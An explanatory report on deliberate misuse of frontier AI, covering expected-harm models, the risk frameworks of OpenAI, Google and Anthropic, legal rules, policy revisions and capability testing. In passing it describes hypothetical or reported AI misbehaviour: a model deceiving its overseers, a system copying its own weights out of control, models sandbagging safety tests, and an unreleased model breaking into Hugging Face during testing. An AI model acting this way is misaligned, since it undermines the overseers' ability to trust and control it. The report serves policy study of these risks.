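# Misuse of frontier AI: the risks developers manage now and those they expect to grow

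## What misuse of AI means and how its risk is reasoned about

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. The term covers a fraudster who has a chatbot write to his victims, a harasser who generates sexual images of someone without her consent, a gang that breaks into company networks with a model's help, and a would-be terrorist who wants advice on making a pathogen. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, forbid all of these uses but reserve their heaviest precautions for a few, particularly biological weapons. They base that priority on expected harm, which depends on how often people will attempt a misuse, how often they will succeed, and how bad the result would be. Complaint records and loss figures provide some evidence of all three for fraud, but there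 is almost no such evidence for biological attack, and much of the disagreement about misuse is over how to respond to that lack of evidence.

### Misuse, misalignment and accident

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms from AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when a model gives human overseers a confident answer that withstands their scrutiny, even though it has the information that the answer is wrong. The paper acknowledges that it uses "knowingly" loosely, to include biases that a model has merely absorbed in training. Mistakes are accidents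 that involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

The distinction matters because mistakes and misuse need different remedies. Ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, does much to prevent mistakes. To guard against a human adversary, a developer has to control who gets access to what and watch for abuse. Making the model better behaved towards its users does not remove the risk of misuse and may increase it, because a tool that reliably does what its user wants does so for bad users too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a future general AI that faithfully served human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk.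 They also hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

A case can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its parameters out of the developer's control. Their definition of misuse covers only harm "against the intent of the developer", so it leaves out harm that the developer intends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines malicious use more plainly as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. That definition can cover harm by a company or a government.

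### Two tracks

Developers deal with misuse in two ways. The broader one is a usage policy that every customer accepts, which prohibits harmful uses from scams and harassment to weapons. Developers enforce it by training models to refuse, running classifiers (separate models that flag or block harmful requests and answers) and banning accounts. The policy applies to every model they offer, however weak.

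The narrow track is a framework for severe risks. It requires the developer to have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has set in advance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A romance scam falls under the usage policy alone, while a request for help with a pathogen falls under both the policy and the framework. For the pathogen request, the framework adds a commitment about how hard it must be to get past the safeguards once the model could give useful help.

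To set a threshold, a developer needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause a harm, the steps they would take, and which step AI would make easier. It has to be more specific than "AI could help terrorists" for an evaluator to test it. For example, a developer might hypothesize that a person with basic biology training, working alone, currently fails because he cannot troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and that a model could do this for him. An evaluator can then test how well the model troubleshoots those protocols.

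The evaluator then measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The result depends on the baseline. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' wordings in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Another measure is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model released after ten equally capable rivals may provide large uplift over the tools of 2021 but pose hardly any marginal risk. If every developer reasons from marginal risk, the total risk can rise even though no single release appears to add much.

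Much of the relevant knowledge is also dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair the flaw or exploit it. A developer therefore cannot remove everything dangerous without also taking it from the defenders, vaccine researchers and teachers who make up most of the demand.

### The chain from intention to harm

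Comparing a rare catastrophe with a common crime requires a common unit, and the usual choice is expected harm over a year. For any one threat model it is a product:

**expected harm = number of willing actors × share who try × chance of success × harm per success**

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of attempts, if each person tries once. Uplift, expressed as risk, is the product of all the terms with AI minus the same product without it.

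Researchers divide the chain slightly differently. Anterola and colleagues combine the first two terms into the number of attempts per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, counts actors and then attempts per actor per year, which suits cybercrime because one gang may attack hundreds of firms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds time. In its model, a novice's chance of success rises with the weeks he puts in, and people differ in how many weeks they are willing to spend. AI lets the novice succeed sooner. Safeguards delay him because he has to spend time looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should withhold. If evading the safeguards takes more time than most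 people will invest, the uplift shrinks towards zero. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

AI can affect any of the factors that determine risk, including the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage they cause. Murray and colleagues built nine models of different cyberattacks and asked experts, along with language models that simulated experts, to estimate how AI of a given ability would change each factor. In seven of the nine, the estimated total risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. In some scenarios this was mostly because AI raised the number of attacks, and in others because it raised the success rate or the damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

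The chain is harder to apply to agents and open-weight models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. If agents can run attacks by themselves, the number of attempts may no longer depend on the number of willing people. Anterola and colleagues name this as one reason their own cyber estimate could be too low. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. More attackers can then use the same abilities with fewer obstacles, so Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for the form of release, which can be higher for open weights than for a model that stays on the company's servers.

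An attacker's chance of success depends on several steps. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. The attacker has to complete all of them, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 0.5 chance of working out what to do and a 0.002 chance of then managing the physical work. The overall chance is 0.001. An AI that removed the information problem entirely would double it to 0.002, and more information would not help after that, because only the laboratory work would stand in the way. This is the best argument for calm about chatbots and biological attacks, but Anterola and colleagues point out two weaknesses in it. Some stages offer several routes, and a person with two independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance, has a 0.19 chance of getting through by at least one. The physical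 work is also getting easier as laboratory automation and biological design software improve.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are all invented to show how the product behaves. Suppose 50 people in the world want to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack and a tenth of them try in a given year, making 5 attempts. Suppose also that there are a million would-be fraudsters and half of them try once, making 500,000 attempts. In this example, AI doubles the success rate in both cases.

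| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success, without AI → with AI | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss, without AI → with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 5 | 0.001 → 0.002 | $1 trillion | $5 billion → $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Fraud | 500,000 | 0.02 → 0.04 | $50,000 | $500 million → $1 billion | $500 million |
| Biological attack, success ten times less likely | 5 | 0.0001 → 0.0002 | $1 trillion | $500 million → $1 billion | $500 million |

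With the first set of numbers, AI adds ten times as much expected loss through biological attacks as through fraud, although fraud happens a hundred thousand times as often. A developer with one unit of effort would put it into biology. If the attack's success rates are ten times lower, as in the last row, the two increases are equal. The ranking therefore depends on whether a novice's chance of success is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and nobody has observed that number.

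Waiting would not reveal it soon either. With AI, the first row implies an average of one successful attack per century, and the last row one per thousand years. The probability of seeing no successful attack in fifty years is about 60% at the first rate and about 95% at the second, so a fifty-year record without one would be only weak evidence of which rate is correct. The fraud row implies an increase from 10,000 to 20,000 successful frauds a year, which banks and police would notice quickly.

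The other terms matter just as much. If the same AI help also led five more people to try the biological attack, the number of attempts and the success rate would both double. The expected loss would rise from $5 billion to $20 billion, an increase three times the one in the table.

Real data show the same asymmetry. Cybercrime at least produces counts, even if they are open to dispute. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 (about $19,000 per complaint), and they treat this as a floor. They adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even in this better-measured domain the range is tenfold, but evidence can narrow it. In biology, they write, none of the three terms in their formula is observable: there have been almost no sophisticated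 attempts, nobody has seen the full sequence succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these numbers carefully, but they cannot check their estimates against outcomes.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model that can carry out a network intrusion from start to finish would add roughly $68 billion of harm a year, using parameter values they chose for illustration. They count no benefit to defenders, and an estimate of gross harm from a dual-use technology is at best an upper bound on the net harm. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, the areas where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenders cancelled three quarters of that part, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

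One argument for putting biology first does not depend on the disputed success rate. Expected value treats a $1 trillion loss once a century as equal to a $10 billion loss every year, but few governments would be indifferent between them. Timing also matters, because a developer that underestimates fraud will find out and can correct course, whereas the first clear proof that it had underestimated biological misuse could be a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues treat severe risks separately for this reason, since one cannot wait for them to happen before deciding how to mitigate them. The argument is sound, but it justifies caution in general and does not quantify how much is warranted.

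This is also why the frameworks use capability thresholds instead of the limits on risk that other industries set. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers such limits more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. It recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. Murray and colleagues object to the resulting practice because, without measuring the risk, nobody can tell how far a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Both concerns are valid, but the objection is strongest where there are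 data to build on, as in cybercrime, because critics can then correct a published estimate. In biology, readers could easily overlook how much of a precise-looking estimate is guesswork.

### From a 2018 forecast to the first safeguards

Concern about AI misuse predates the chatbots that made it pressing. In February 2017, a workshop in Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. A year later, 26 authors published its results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which forecast three changes over about the next five years. Existing attacks would become cheaper, so more people would carry them out, more often and against more targets. New attacks would appear that had been impractical for humans alone. Attacks would also become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. In terms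 of the harm chain, the first change increases the number of people who can attempt an attack. The report sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, with drones as the leading physical case. It had no separate heading for biological weapons, which dominate the later policies.

Developers began publishing policies on severe risks in 2023. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. For a while these were commitments about future models. Anthropic, for example, had deployed all its models up to that point under ASL-2, the baseline level of its policy, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological,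 radiological and nuclear weapons.

That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the next level, ASL-3, which aims to make catastrophic misuse harder and to protect the model's parameters from theft (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company acknowledged that it had not established that the model needed this protection. Under its policy, being unable to show that a model was far enough below the threshold was sufficient reason to apply it. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. As a precaution, it treated the system as highly capable in biology, without definitive evidence that a novice could use it to do serious harm.

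## What developers' published policies put first

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI took precautions with ChatGPT agent, under rules each company had written in advance. Anthropic calls its capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger "if-then" commitments. The capabilities a company names in the "if" part show which misuses it puts first. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all name biological and chemical weapons. They differ on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation, and none sets a threshold for fraud, sexual imagery or surveillance.

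### The three main frameworks

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI watches an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on a framework that Meta had recently published:

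- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale just defined.
- Net new: with the tools of 2021, say, nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could avert it.

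OpenAI finds that three abilities meet its criteria and calls them tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research. It keeps a separate list of research categories, which might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. Most of these concern a model's own conduct, such as deliberately underperforming in a safety test. The exception is nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI used to track. OpenAI says it moved them because a working nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

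Each tracked category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model opens an unprecedented kind of route. In biology, a model is High if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process through connected equipment without human help. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates either entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or devise and execute new attack strategies given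 only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model it rates High. For a model it rates Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because someone could steal the model or the model could cause harm inside the company.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. It sets these levels for three kinds of misuse. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber level is similar but concerns high-impact attacks. The level for harmful manipulation, which Google labels exploratory,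 concerns models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

In version 3.1, Google also introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. Among the misuse domains, only CBRN has one. Once a model reaches a tracked or critical level, Google may release it externally only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. At a critical level, that body must also have a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the deployment is safe enough.

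Google's wording requires more judgment from evaluators than OpenAI's does. Two competent testers could disagree about whether a model provides "sufficient uplift" with cyberattacks, but they could agree on whether it had broken into a hardened system unaided. Google's wording has the advantage of tying the level directly to expected harm, since a model could pass a demanding technical test and still add little danger if, for instance, defenders had the same tool.

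Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) contains the most detailed definitions for weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and deploy them.

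CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without advanced AI, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and few of them would agree to help. A model crosses CB-2 if it can functionally replace that specialist through the whole process from design to dissemination. Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can cross the threshold even if last year's model was nearly as good.

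Anthropic's other two thresholds concern misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. None of the four covers cyber misuse, which the company handles through its Usage Policy and other safety work. OpenAI, by contrast, designated a model Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, in its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, and may do so more strictly than a rival with a formal threshold. But it has not stated in this policy how good at hacking a model must be before the company has to restrict it.

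| Area | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Critical level and a lower tracked level | Thresholds for non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Same levels as biology and chemistry | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Critical level | No separate threshold |
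| Manipulation and persuasion | Outside the framework | Critical level, exploratory | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Critical levels | Threshold |
| Models evading human control | Research categories | Tracked level | Threshold |
| Fraud, sexual imagery, surveillance | Usage policies and other safeguards | Other responsibility practices | Usage Policy |

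Other developers have made similar choices. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, covers the same risks plus loss of control. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks and biological threats and, as Google does, treats large-scale persuasion as a severe risk.

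### Applying the criteria

OpenAI's five criteria are the clearest public account of why a developer would rank one misuse above another. The table applies them to four cases. OpenAI did not make these judgements, and several are debatable.

| Criterion | Pandemic pathogen | Attack on a power grid | Romance scam | Election persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, through tests of laboratory knowledge | Yes, on simulated networks | Partly, through trials of deception | Partly: trials measure opinions more easily than votes |
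| Severe | Yes, potentially millions of deaths | Only if the outage is wide and long | Not for any one scam | Not directly |
| Net new | Yes, if the attacker is a novice | Yes for a small gang, less so for a state | In cost and scale | In cost and scale |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | For the victim, often; for society, no | Usually slow, but hard to undo after a vote |

A contagious pathogen meets every criterion, although there is some uncertainty about measurement. OpenAI envisages millions of deaths at its Critical level, with few societal safeguards available. Nobody can take back a contagious pathogen once it is released, and a vaccine may take months.

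The power grid is a less certain case because it depends on who the attacker is and how long the outage lasts. A capable state could attack a grid before 2021, so AI help for that state would not obviously be net new. If a model enabled a criminal gang to do the same, the type of attacker would be new. A few hours without electricity in one city would fall far below OpenAI's severity bar, but weeks without it across a large region could exceed it. This explains why OpenAI's cyber levels refer to hardened targets and critical systems rather than hacking in general.

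A single romance scam clearly falls below OpenAI's severity threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, but romance scams and other online crime taken together might meet it. OpenAI does not state that the damage must come from one event, and Anterola and colleagues put worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year. Fraud could also meet the net-new criterion, since OpenAI counts an outcome as new if attackers could not previously achieve it at the same scale or cost. A model that lets five people run ten thousand convincing romance scams at once might well qualify.

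The last criterion most clearly excludes fraud. Losses accumulate over months, so banks have time to block payments, the police can warn people and the developer can ban accounts. The exclusion reflects a judgement that society can respond in time, and does not mean that fraud is small. If AI fraud grew faster than banks could adapt, OpenAI would have grounds under its own criteria to reconsider.

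Sexual imagery made without consent fails for a different reason. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, which leaves out most of what the victim suffers. The case does satisfy "instantaneous or irremediable" about as well as a cyberattack does, because the victim feels the harm at once and often can never get every copy removed. The severity measure also leaves out most of the harm from surveillance. A government that uses AI to read ten million people's messages may frighten them out of political activity without killing anyone or costing them money. The definition of severe harm therefore excludes both cases, regardless of how often they happen.

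Only usage policies therefore cover them, and the company has set no level of ability for them at which it would have to hold back a model until its safeguards improved.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

OpenAI's original framework included persuasion as a category, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them need a society-wide remedy. It pointed to its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture or video came from, and to state legislation on the same subject.

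OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other measures that now cover persuasion: the Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave; restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations that look for influence operations among its users. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency.

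Google added harmful manipulation to its framework later in 2025. It thinks misuse of a highly manipulative model could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. Its definition covers influence "over the course of interactions with the model", which includes long private conversations as well as mass social media posts. Google warns that research on manipulation is at an early stage and that it may change the definition substantially. It also argues against very costly protection of the model's parameters, because it thinks manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

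Despite their different decisions, Google and OpenAI both treat harmful manipulation as a young area of risk that needs more research, and both expect society to provide part of the defence. Google has committed to assess manipulation before a major release and to prepare a safety case if a model reaches the level, while OpenAI relies more on catching abuse after release.

OpenAI's approach to influence operations makes sense because investigators can recognise one from a network of accounts posting the same claims, which a pre-release test of a single model cannot reveal. But this kind of monitoring is less suited to a model that gradually changes its users' views in private, where there may be no network to find. Google's category is better designed for that problem, if someone can develop a test for it. Leaving persuasion out until a reliable test exists is also risky, because a company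 has less reason to develop tests for a category it does not track.

### What the law requires

Since 2025, companies have not been entirely free to choose their risk categories. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

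OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, covers all four European categories. Manipulation, which OpenAI had removed a year earlier, is back in one of its official frameworks, with election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion as explicit examples. But while cyber offence and CBRN each have three tiers of increasing ability, manipulation has none. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, so the European rules do not seem to have changed its view of how to address the risk so far.

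The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals and led to 100 deaths would meet only the legal document's threshold. Even the legal document does not cover ordinary fraud, because the "single incident" requirement excludes harm that consists of many small losses.

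OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also separates its own risk policy from legal compliance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while a separate compliance document deals with SB 53's numerical definition.

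This arrangement lets a company promise more than the law requires while keeping those promises in a voluntary policy that no regulator enforces. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint along these lines from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin considers the company's compliance document weaker than its scaling policy and objects that the compliance document contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

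### Severe harms and present harms

A woman who has lost her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot, or a pupil whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, could reasonably ask why the strictest safeguards are meant to prevent a deliberate pandemic, which nobody has yet caused with AI, when she has already been harmed. The companies chose the units of harm that make her case look minor, and they have a commercial interest in these priorities. Refusing a few questions about virology loses them little business, whereas strict controls on images or marketing text would annoy many paying customers.

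OpenAI says in its framework that it sets a high bar so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. It adds that experience from past deployments helps with existing risks but cannot be the only guide to new ones, because some safeguards must be in place before a harm first occurs. This is a sound argument for checking biological abilities before release, since a developer may be unable to correct a mistake that leads to a pandemic, as it could with one that leads to fraud.

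But the reply does not settle how much effort each harm should receive. Though severity is a good reason to have a gate before release, severity alone is a poor rule for dividing the whole safety budget, because the benefit of an additional week of work also matters. Suppose that a company already has a strong classifier for biology, and another week of engineering would barely improve it. If the same week could stop most sexual images of real people, the company should spend it on the images, even if it regards a pandemic as incomparably worse.

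Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies divide their effort well among different kinds of misuse. For each category of risk it tracks, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations and its reasons for releasing a major model. Its framework contains no similar promise for fraud or sexual imagery. The concern that companies neglect such harms may be mistaken, but they could do more to answer it by publishing comparable results for the harms their users already cause.

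### Who decides what counts as misuse

In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US Department of Defense over uses that no capability threshold covers. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the dispute among the decisions he cited in the company's defence. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that those decisions involved substantial sacrifice.

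Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent. By that definition, a lawful surveillance programme could be misuse with Anthropic's model and legitimate with a competitor's, only because the two developers wrote different contracts. Google's framework refers instead to "threat actors" who use a model to cause harm. Most people would take that to mean terrorists or criminals, not the government of the country where the company is based.

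One argument for the department's position is democratic. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither has much control over a company's usage policy. If every supplier imposed its own conditions, the limits on military force would depend partly on which company had won the contract. But a lawful use can still cause serious harm, particularly if legislators wrote the law before software could analyse everything an agency collects. A developer may also know better how often its model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal if the model is selecting people to kill.

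Neither argument gives one party the right to decide everything. A company is surely entitled to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous. But its refusal protects the public only while other capable suppliers also refuse, so a usage policy is a weak substitute for a law on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The same discretion lets companies extend the meaning of misuse to include abuse of the model itself. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that a revised usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models. Anthropic means the rule for extreme cases only, and it has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

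### Rules that the companies can change

A published framework is evidence of what a company has promised, but not evidence that it has measured its models correctly or that its safeguards work. Companies can usually revise these promises, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so on important points.

Fortune (2025) reports that, before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 of its framework removed the low and medium levels and allows the release of a High model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Some experts praised the update's clearer categories and greater attention to emerging threats, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, expressed concern. Both reactions are understandable. A rule against releasing capable models would have become very hard to keep as every leading model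 improved, but a promise that a developer drops when it becomes hard to keep offers limited protection.

Anthropic's policy has changed more often, with five versions taking effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now separates the measures it plans to take alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Calvin's list of complaints describes the same change as abandoning the commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic may pause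 whenever it thinks this appropriate, but does not oblige it to.

Smaller revisions can matter as well. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy's version history that version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by a service that tracks company terms, the earlier wording concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification. The new definition is more precise, but it also looks harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a good deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Outside readers cannot tell whether the change affects which models cross the threshold without Anthropic's test results under both definitions.

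In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that level for its forthcoming model Astra. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to Astra's abilities and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had come to think that the framework, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

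OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. It designated Astra Critical under the existing framework on 1 September. It was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it gave a specialised hacking model the same rating, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new practices, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. These may well be stricter than the 2025 rules, but anyone who wants to know what OpenAI currently requires has to combine an old framework with several later announcements.

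The 2025 text calls for halting further development of Critical models until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not have to.

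Anthropic has gone somewhat further by planning external reviews of its risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request them. Such reviews would be more informative than a company's own verdict. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Publishing this was commendable, but Anthropic itself judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

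Companies can also relax their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google likewise considers which abilities other public models already offer. Each company can argue that its decision adds little risk beyond what already exists, but this approach lets the least careful developer influence the standard for all the others.

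Both companies acknowledge that voluntary rules are not enough. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation after arguing that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

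OpenAI has suggested a different basis for shared thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which the company favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Every developer can calculate perplexity, and it would give regulators one scale for models of all kinds. On its own, however, it would be a poor guide to misuse, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how much they help with a pathogen or a cyber intrusion, depending on their training data, tools and safeguards.

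## Tests of what the models can do

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, so developers have to test a model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. Testers give the model tasks, from answering questions about viruses to breaking into a simulated company, and judge whether the results show the ability described in the framework. Cybersecurity tests have come fairly close to the real activity, but nobody can safely test the harmful act itself in biology, so developers test parts of it and rely much more on judgement.

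### How testers measure an ability

The cheapest method is an automated set of questions or short problems. A program marks the answers, so a developer can repeat the test on every new version of a model. But a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body established in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models, gave its own questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that leading models have since far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. When a model is that far ahead, a slightly higher score is little evidence that it has become more dangerous. A model that knows the answers also may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed, so AISI tests models on writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory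 work too.

Longer tasks are closer to actual misuse. The tester gives the model tools such as a terminal, states a goal and lets it work for hours. For abilities that software can't score, developers use expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate how useful it was. These specialists are few, and they often disagree.

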